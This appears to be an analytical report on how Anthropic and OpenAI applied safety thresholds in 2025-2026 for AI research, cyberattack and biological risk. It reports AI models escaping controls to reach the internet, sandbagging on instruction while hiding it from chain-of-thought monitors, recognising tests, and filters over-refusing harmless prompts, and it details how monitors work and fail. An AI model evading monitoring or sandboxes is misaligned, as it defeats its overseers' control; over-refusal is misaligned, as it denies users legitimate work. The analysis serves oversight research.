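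Anthropic found no model to be over the revised threshold in the decisions it published up to August 2026. It judged Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, to be comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AI research and below the threshold, according to Mint Research's *The audits behind Claude Opus 5's numbers* (2026). Three weeks later it published a risk report covering its models up to mid-July, including one it had no plans to release.

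That model, which the report calls Model 2, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic uses it heavily for coding and generating data. Withholding it from sale does not rule out the danger of automated research, which comes from how the developer uses a model internally.

The evidence had improved since the survey of 16 staff. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a new test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of real problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, an earlier version called Mythos Preview 54.8%, and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. It left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so the scores understate how much of the ordinary work these models can do. However, finding the cause of a known fault is only one part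 of research, and choosing what to investigate may be harder to automate.

A number like 85% is useful because outsiders can hold Anthropic to it. If a later model scores 90% and the company decides that the test was too easy, it will have to explain why.

The evidence is weaker for the other way of crossing the threshold, doubling the pace of research. According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Counting code would not show whether the pace had doubled. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold rise in code per engineer "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

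The July amendment did not decide this case, because Anthropic put the speed-up below double even compared with a world without AI, and a model would have missed the April threshold too. But the amendment may matter soon. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's index of AI capabilities was still rising on roughly its old trend, with the Mythos models several months ahead of that trend, while the company believed that AI was speeding up its research. Steady progress with growing help from AI is close to the situation Anthropic had just excluded.

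Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and, according to Mowshowitz, revised its February estimate to match. As Karnofsky's account predicts, a company that no longer faced a pause volunteered bad news about itself, including a correction to an earlier finding.

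The abandoned lower level would probably have caused trouble for Anthropic by August. Mowshowitz writes that substantial numbers of its engineers were saying that the company might be able to fully replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic had asked 16 people nearly the same question about Opus 4.6. Under the old rules, it would have had to show that its models were safely below AI R&D-4, and it is hard to see how it could have done so. It would then have had to make an affirmative case on misalignment. The August report does argue at length that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, though Mowshowitz found parts of the argument unconvincing. Anthropic made this argument under a general duty to report, which applies whether or not it finds that a model has reached a dangerous level.

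Defenders of the high threshold can point out that Anthropic intends it as an early warning. The company worries most about an acceleration that brings an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a single year. The policy gives a ninefold increase as its example of a normal year, so a thousandfold increase equals a little over three years of progress. The threshold is two years of progress in one, so the warning would come very early for the extreme end of that range but only slightly early for the mild end. METR had raised a related worry in its review, that progress could speed up enormously without any model having replaced the whole staff if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction.

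Mowshowitz expects AI companies to treat their thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects a company to change a threshold or otherwise ignore it if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. He credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with good decisions so far about which models to release. But he wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a product will always find reasons to make an exception.

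### OpenAI's lower and lighter threshold

OpenAI has kept a threshold similar to the one Anthropic dropped. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it is as valuable as an engineer assisting each researcher. An assistant can be valuable without being able to replace anyone, so this threshold may be easier to reach than AI R&D-4 was, and it is far easier to reach than doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's description of its research in August, with AI writing most of the code and the work going significantly faster, suggests that its models would at least come close to OpenAI's threshold.

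OpenAI concluded in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that the model did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. The company's framework has no obvious way to measure how useful an assistant is, and the share of research tasks an agent finishes does not directly show whether it has reached the threshold. An agent that often fails may still be as useful as a good colleague if its mistakes are easy to spot, but it may be of little use if someone has to check everything it does.

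At High, self-improvement requires only security against theft, which a model rated High for cyberattack already needs. Adding the self-improvement rating to such a coding agent would barely reduce sales or slow research, so commercial pressure is a poor explanation for a "below High" finding in this category. It could more easily explain why OpenAI required so few safeguards at that rating.

Anthropic's threshold triggers more requirements than OpenAI's, including close monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, but a model has to be far more capable to reach it. Under OpenAI's policy, a lab whose AI did most of its junior research work could be over the threshold and have to do little beyond strengthening security. Under Anthropic's, the same lab could be below the threshold and have to produce only the reports that Anthropic publishes anyway.

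## Restrictions on Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra over cyberattack risk

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each acknowledged that a flagship model had dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, and OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack risk. Critics would expect developers to be slow to make such admissions, because limits on hacking ability also affect paying programmers. These are therefore the strongest cases against the worry that commercial value leads to lenient thresholds, although OpenAI put Astra on general release two days after confirming the rating.

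### Anthropic held back a model its framework did not cover

Anthropic offered Mythos in a restricted rollout rather than releasing it to the public because the model could find security flaws in software by itself, according to the news site Claw Times. No rule required this, since Anthropic's policy does not track cyberattack capabilities. In 2024, the policy listed cyber operations among the abilities to investigate but set no capability threshold for them.

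Anthropic could have sold Mythos without breaking its own rules. By not doing so, it gave up sales to security firms and presumably to programmers as well, given Mythos Preview's score on the CoBench research test.

Anthropic's restraint is more impressive without a threshold, but less dependable. The company had set no written level of danger and listed no required safeguards, so outsiders could not tell what would have to change before it sold such a model to everyone. It could have reversed its decision the next week without breaking a promise.

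In June, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards, generally available. The US Commerce Department then ordered its suspension, which has since ended. Any sales Anthropic lost during the suspension are not evidence of how much it would give up by choice, because the government imposed the restriction.

### How Astra came to be released

OpenAI's sequence of decisions began with the Hugging Face break-in in July. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading public model at the time; Astra was not involved. The research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

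| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped running its strongest models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let jobs resume one by one |
| After the July break-in, exact dates unpublished | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
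| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run |
| September 1 | Confirmed Critical, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra broadly, with its most advanced cyber functions limited to vetted users |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. A coding agent spends much of this stage running programs and using tools, so this is when a model skilled at hacking has the most opportunity to do damage before it is sold.

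The pause looks like an application of OpenAI's framework, since the company had promised to halt development of a Critical model, but OpenAI has described the cause in two ways. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also cited the finding about Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that, after the break-in, it had paused certain training for two weeks to strengthen its systems.

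The second account is more specific, and it makes the pause weaker evidence that thresholds restrain companies. A break-in to another company's systems would have alarmed OpenAI's leaders, lawyers and customers even without a safety framework. The finding about Astra had separate, narrower effects. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal Astra activities that fell short of stricter controls, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

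The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not follow, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. The same article mentions recent cyber incidents at every major AI lab, which makes Anthropic's claim harder to accept.

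### Was Astra really Critical?

OpenAI's main evidence that Astra could break into many well-protected systems unaided came from tests by its own security experts. They gave Astra a goal, some standard tools, and the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, in about a day and a half for the browser and within 12 hours for the operating system. OpenAI then had Astra write reports and fixes, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers.

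Two targets are not "many", and outside testers got a more mixed result. Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

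A company looking for a reason to stay at High could have found one in these results. The wording could be read narrowly in several places, and OpenAI had shown in February, with GPT-5.3-Codex, that it could find a narrow reading when it wanted one. It also discounted evidence that pointed towards Critical. Astra scored 100% on one public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI warned that the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. On a new test that OpenAI built from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, Astra again did far better than its predecessor.

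OpenAI also deserves credit for its timing. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical, one day after reaching that conclusion and more than three weeks before it was sure.

OpenAI had other reasons to be strict. California law requires the company to follow its own framework, and it was already under scrutiny for the July break-in. If it had rated Astra High and another incident had followed, the rating would have looked like concealment. Those pressures can offset a commercial motive without removing it, and they might be weaker in a year with fewer incidents.

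In the same system card, OpenAI judged Astra below High for AI self-improvement. The model found the causes of 78% of a set of real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, below the score that would have indicated High. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, a different finding would have changed little.

### What the framework requires at Critical

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework uses the same words for biological and chemical weapons and for self-improvement.

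| What the framework says | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused the work that did not meet new controls, and continued smaller-scale work under them |
| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently during development, whatever the plans for release | Isolated Astra's test environments, encrypted its files and monitored its use of tools |
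| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced on August 18 that it would change the framework, and released Astra under the old one |
| Have the Safety Advisory Group judge the safeguards, with the final decision left to OpenAI's leaders | Followed this procedure |

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. It could argue that the instruction to halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and that it specified them as soon as it suspected the model was Critical, so jobs that met the new controls could continue. That is a fair reading of "until". The instruction may not even have formally applied in August, when OpenAI only suspected that the model was Critical.

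But if so, the instruction, the strictest in OpenAI's framework, never took effect, because OpenAI at no point both called Astra Critical and regarded its development as unsafe. When it first said that a model was Critical, on September 1, it had already restarted its largest run, and it declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. A rule that applies only after a formal finding gives a company reason to finish its safeguards before making the finding. OpenAI behaved better than that by acting on suspicion.

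The framework also did not define a Critical standard. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards, and it refers throughout to a "High standard" that these should meet, but OpenAI had planned to define the Critical equivalent before it was needed. It did so in the summer of 2026, with a nearly finished flagship model awaiting release. The company then judged for itself whether it had met the standard.

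None of this shows that the safeguards were bad. A standard written in 2025 would have been guesswork, and after July OpenAI knew much more about how its models escape. But outsiders have no earlier standard to compare the safeguards with.

### What the restraint cost

OpenAI's clearest figure is for monitoring, which it said uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model) being monitored. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff. The 20% varies a good deal between jobs and applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing.

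OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers when it released Astra, covering nearly all work in which the model uses tools. It called the computing cost significant but gave no percentage. Suppose a task costs OpenAI $1 of computing, it charges $2, and monitoring adds the same 20%. Its profit falls from $1.00 to $0.80. Unlike the cost of a delay, this cost recurs with every task, and it falls on the coding agents that earn the most.

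OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to security. A programmer whose agent stops overnight has a reason to try a competitor. OpenAI said it expected more of this friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Delay probably cost OpenAI more than any of this, though nobody outside the company can quantify it. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August a significant number of research jobs were still waiting for approval, and the largest planned training run was on hold until August 28. OpenAI could have used the computing power for other work in the meantime, but the models that depended on that run will arrive later.

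Testing, by contrast, was cheap. One part of the automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its October rate. The total was higher, because the estimate excludes the attacking models and other rounds of testing. Even if testing cost a hundred times as much, a company would have little reason to skimp on it to save money, though it might do so to save weeks.

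### How much of Astra's ability went unsold

OpenAI runs an access programme for security professionals called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. According to Claw Times, it began as a pilot in February, after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, with $10 million in credits for vetted organisations. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Members need extra account security to use Daybreak Blue, the tier that unlocks advanced defensive work. OpenAI monitors them and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

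OpenAI first gave a small group of testers advanced access to Astra and planned to widen that access through Daybreak Blue. The table shows how often two models completed security tasks for ordinary users and for users with advanced access.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a flaw can be exploited | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
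| Simulating an attack to test an organisation's defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The restriction depends on the user. Ordinary customers get almost no help with either task, while approved customers get help most of the time. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate set of advanced cyber tasks that went beyond what the programme is meant to allow.

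The columns for ordinary access suggest that the restrictions cost OpenAI less in lost sales than they might seem to. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, already refused nearly all of these requests, so moving to Critical took very little away from ordinary customers. OpenAI did give up the chance to sell them Astra's greater ability, but the system card gives no sign that it would have sold that ability freely at High either. Most of the new cost at Critical came from monitoring and slower development.

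Customers who disliked the interruptions also soon had an alternative. On September 22, OpenAI added two cheaper models to the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for cyber and gave them the safeguards it had used for the previous generation. A customer who moved from Astra to Sol would still be paying OpenAI.

### Restricted access is also a product

A company can still sell a model that it restricts to vetted customers. A security firm that needs to check whether a flaw is dangerous will pay for a model that can do it, and may pay more because the ordinary version refuses. Claw Times reported that, in the week Anthropic announced the restricted rollout of Mythos, OpenAI was preparing a separate cybersecurity product for selected partners.

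In life sciences, OpenAI sells GPT-6 Rosalind only to vetted customers, at three times the price of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞. The higher price may simply reflect a better model, but it shows that a company can restrict a product to vetted customers and still charge more for it than for its predecessor.

*GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a critical blog post, calls the Critical label both an admission and an advertisement, because "no buyer has ever passed on a product for being too powerful". This is too strong, since a bank might well hesitate to give its files to an agent whose maker says it can break into well-protected systems, and a Critical rating attracts regulators' attention. But the label probably does help sales to security customers, and OpenAI's announcement did report Astra's test results in some detail.

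Restricting cyber ability costs a company less than it first appears to. If, hypothetically, half of the potential customers for advanced hacking tools pass the vetting and pay double, the company loses no revenue. This applies less to Mythos, because Anthropic held back the whole model, including the ordinary coding ability that millions of programmers might have paid for.

Selling to defenders can also be the safest policy, because they need to find flaws before attackers do and a model withheld from everyone would not help them. But a company can profit from this kind of caution, so it is weak evidence that the company would accept a real loss for safety.

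### Were the safeguards ready?

OpenAI published reasons to think Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tried to trick the models into giving harmful cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The attempts were deliberately difficult, and the models ran without the extra filters OpenAI uses for customers. Four outside companies searched for serious ways around the full set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new ones, which the company says it has addressed.

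OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. It gave each model extremely hard or impossible hacking exercises and placed decoy systems nearby, which a model could attack instead of solving the exercise. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never attacked them.

A perfect score here is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would otherwise. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra wrote in its reasoning on 8.8% of tasks that it might be in a test, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI revised the system card six days after release to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

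A more serious weakness is that the monitoring depends partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra can control what it writes there much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities this way.

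OpenAI instructed the model to deceive in these tests, and it has not reported Astra deceiving on its own to hide an ability. Monitors that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack on the decoys. Even so, the safeguard that requires so much computing from OpenAI became less reliable with the model that needed it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether it would succeed. The institute had too little time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. OpenAI reported both the finding and the unfinished tests in the system card, but still released the model, although those tests concerned one of its two main safeguards against a misaligned Critical model. A few more weeks would have allowed the institute to finish.

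Protection is also incomplete for some customers. The monitor runs alongside the agent's work instead of approving each step, so harm can happen before it intervenes. For certain requests through OpenAI's API, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

### After the release

The new controls failed once within three weeks. On September 20, an agent working on a training task used a flaw in its environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after that, 日本時事新聞 reports.

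In August, OpenAI said that staff should pause the activity behind any of its most urgent alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The September alert may not have been in that class, but if it was, OpenAI missed its deadline by two hours.

OpenAI's response was expensive. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and it added two independent barriers. No published threshold seems to have required this, and OpenAI could not have done it to clear the way for Astra's launch, because Astra was already on sale. This second pause is better evidence than the first that OpenAI is willing to bear a cost, because the incident was minor and the agent gained only limited internet access.

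OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18, describes a central control that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on the model's good behaviour, filters and investigations of misuse.

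The new document describes what OpenAI does now. It is not the revised Preparedness Framework that the company promised in August, which had not appeared by late November. It does not replace the thresholds or, as far as the published accounts show, write down a general Critical standard. OpenAI has therefore been selling a Critical model for almost three months under a framework that it expected to update before it had such a model.

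### Costly restraint, or a deadline met

One reading of the Astra episode is that the framework worked. OpenAI found an alarming ability in its most valuable product, announced it promptly, slowed its research, accepted permanent computing overhead and limited the most dangerous functions to vetted users. If commercial value made cyber thresholds lenient in practice, it should have been easiest to see here, but OpenAI did not use the excuses available to it.

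The timing allows a more sceptical reading. OpenAI first suspected that the model was Critical on August 7 and put it on general sale on September 3. In those 27 days it decided what a Critical model required, built or finished the safeguards, tested them and judged them sufficient. A company determined to ship would have wanted to reach that judgement at about the same time.

The work began well before those 27 days, though. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February, and it began hardening its research systems after the July break-in, about two months before the launch. Hundreds of capable people working on one problem with the help of strong AI models can also work quickly without being hasty. But the work OpenAI left unfinished does count against it, namely the incomplete outside tests, the weaker monitoring of Astra's reasoning and the unwritten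 standard.

The two readings are compatible if commercial pressure affected how OpenAI responded once its Critical threshold was met. Critics usually watch whether a company applies its threshold, and OpenAI applied this one strictly. But it was flexible about the response, treating a partial slowdown as a "halt" and accepting as sufficient whatever safeguards it had ready and could defend in early September. Pressure to release a flagship model explains this flexibility well, though that pressure would have been just as strong if the alarming capability had been biological, since the delay would have cost as much.

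That comparison is not yet possible because OpenAI rated Astra High, not Critical, for biological and chemical weapons. Astra did not come close enough on any of OpenAI's four current tests for the Critical level to change that rating. Until a model reaches that level, nobody can say whether OpenAI would also settle its safeguards against a new pathogen in 27 days.

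## Biological weapons, where safeguards came early

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has declared a model over its highest threshold for biological weapons, but since 2025 both have treated models as over the lower one without waiting for proof of danger. Critics who suspect companies of leniency about lucrative capabilities can explain this strictness too by saying that it costs the companies almost nothing. If the critics are right, the biological safeguards should be cheap, and the companies should have relaxed them where they became expensive.

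### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which it released on May 22, 2025. To prevent misuse, Anthropic runs classifiers, small automated systems that check conversations as they happen and block those that could help someone make a weapon. ASL-3 also includes measures to protect the model's weights from theft by criminals, terrorists or corporate spies.

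Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but its *System card* (2025) for the model reported that the company could not rule out significant help to people with basic technical training. In one trial, participants who used Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of participants who had only the internet. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to act as though Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

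OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for biological and chemical weapons. The company wrote in the system card that it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February it had warned that its models were close to having this ability.

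OpenAI trained the agent to refuse more biological requests and monitored conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picked out those about biology, and a slower reasoning model judged whether their content was dangerous. With these safeguards in place, OpenAI began releasing the agent to paying subscribers the same day.

### Where doubt counts

Anthropic's 2025 rule about doubt covered AI research as well as weapons, but in February 2026 the company relied on its staff survey to put Claude Opus 4.6 below the AI research threshold. It has since changed the burden of proof in the policy itself, which now considers that threshold met "if we determine" that its conditions hold. For weapons, Anthropic still resolves doubt in favor of caution at the lower threshold, which it calls CB-1. For example, it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating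 it as having CB-1 capabilities".

Revenue could explain the contrast, but only imperfectly. Crossing the research threshold in February would have added few formal duties, and OpenAI was also cautious in a lucrative domain when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking without definitive evidence.

The height of the threshold fits Anthropic's decisions better than commercial value does. Anthropic is no quicker to declare its higher biological threshold crossed than its AI research threshold. The biological threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could guide a team through making such a weapon, so testers examine separate steps, and a single weak step is enough to support a finding that the model falls short. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's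 finding for that model rested mostly on its poor strategic judgement, weak ideas and badly calibrated advice in exercises with human testers. Each of these weaknesses is a good reason to doubt that the model could do the whole job, but they don't show how much of it the model could do.

### The footnote on insiders

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first using it. Until May 14, 2025, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defined as those who have standing access to systems that process the model's weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the model.

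Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the danger at the lower biological threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters for anyone who learns it, was more likely to lead to such use than a theft. It also thought the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risk.

The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but Anthropic can repair a jailbreak, whereas it could never withdraw weights that a thief had published. The company was relying on such a theft being very unlikely. It may well have been right, but the same was true a week earlier, when the standard still covered most of these employees.

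The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could deliver by the release. Karnofsky has called protection against staff with authorised access unrealistic in the time available. Without the change, Anthropic might have had to delay Opus 4, which it was selling mainly as a coding model. Commercial pressure probably loosened a biological safeguard, and that pressure came from the cost of delaying the whole product.

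Anthropic's safeguards against misuse had an unintended gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors who hired them could not have screened out even an unskilled would-be attacker. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging.

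Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did no harm, but Anthropic's strictest safeguard went unchecked for eleven months in one part of its operations. Carelessness explains that better than commercial pressure, since closing the gap would not have reduced sales.

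### What the filters cost

A biology filter has to inspect conversations on every subject to find the dangerous ones, so it uses computing power on programmers' requests too. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a version close to practical use added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. That is comparable to the overhead of OpenAI's later monitoring of its most capable models. The filter also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

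The extra computing that filters needed then fell quickly, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, described a system that added only about 1% and refused about one ordinary request in 2,000. Biological filtering takes little computing today partly because Anthropic worked to make it more efficient, which its policy gave it a reason to do. The early filters could have used nearly a quarter more computing on the models that earned the most, so strictness in biology probably had a commercial cost at first.

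False positives became a much bigger problem with Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier blocks a question, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. This frustrated legitimate users, as Anthropic had expected.

Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the classifier fired at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* includes his complaint and similar reports from other users. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's most lucrative product, and the report does not establish whether a biology filter or another safety filter was responsible. Either way,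 filters meant for dangerous subjects were interrupting the product's customers.

On August 7, Anthropic released a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should now rarely notice a switch. But Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so it is not usable for professional biology or drug development.

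The restriction was commercially awkward because Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported the promotion and the backlash from researchers who learned that their questions would go to an older model. Anthropic also offers scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but it limits biologists and chemists to its Opus models, one tier below Fable, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*.

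Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology filters. The company has also worked with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life-science research. As with OpenAI's programme for security firms, vetting recovers some of the lost sales, but it takes time, and small laboratories may find it harder to qualify than large drug companies.

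The very broad filter had real drawbacks, but Anthropic accepted them to avoid delaying Fable 5. It explained that building a more precise filter first would have taken weeks or months, which might have cost it billions of dollars. Blocking biologists let everyone else start using the model, and the biologists still received answers from a weaker Claude model, for which Anthropic presumably still charged. Critics are right that this was cheaper than delay, but it was also safer than releasing the model with a narrow, untested filter.

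### How dangerous are the models?

The best direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material.

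Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

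So the models that prompted the 2025 precautions probably did not give novices the skills of a virologist. The trial cannot rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished that it would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It is also better evidence about lab skills than about planning. Opus 4 made people's written plans much better, but growing cells takes practice that a chatbot cannot easily supply.

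Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model scored 47% on a virology test on which human experts averaged 22%. The more capable Mythos Preview scored 57%. For seven of ten pathogens, Opus 4.8 also designed DNA fragments that got past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using models this strong.

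There is also some evidence that people want AI help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO (2026) reports that in one case someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos models. These few attempts show that there is misuse for the filters to block, but not that anyone came close to a weapon.

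### Rewriting the higher threshold

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Two days later it released Claude Opus 4.8.

| Element | April 2026 | May 2026 | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" people who pose a threat | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expert skill | Harder to reach |
| How much of the work | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | The "end-to-end" design and deployment of a weapon | Harder to reach |
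| Who it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Mixed |
| How bad the harm could be | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to reach |
| Compared with what | Not stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Easier to reach as models improve |

Anthropic's system card called the revision a clarification of what the company had always intended. In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Mowshowitz called it a weakening, because the new text sets "a strictly harder threshold to pass". He doubted that a shortage of world-leading specialists is the only barrier that matters, and thought a well-funded state programme might succeed with second-tier virologists. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also concludes that the revision raises the threshold.

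The critics are right about the overall direction, but "strictly" goes too far because Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm the threshold requires. A model that could replace a leading specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would meet the May threshold but might not have met the April one. But a model can greatly help a weapons team long before it can replace the team's rarest expert, so the first two changes probably matter most in practice.

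In 2025 Anthropic defined a similar threshold as bringing a team with the skills of new PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state programme. In Anthropic's defence, the May 2026 wording is closer to that definition than the April wording was. But the 2025 text also listed "substantially accelerating existing processes" as a way to cross the threshold, and the new text does not.

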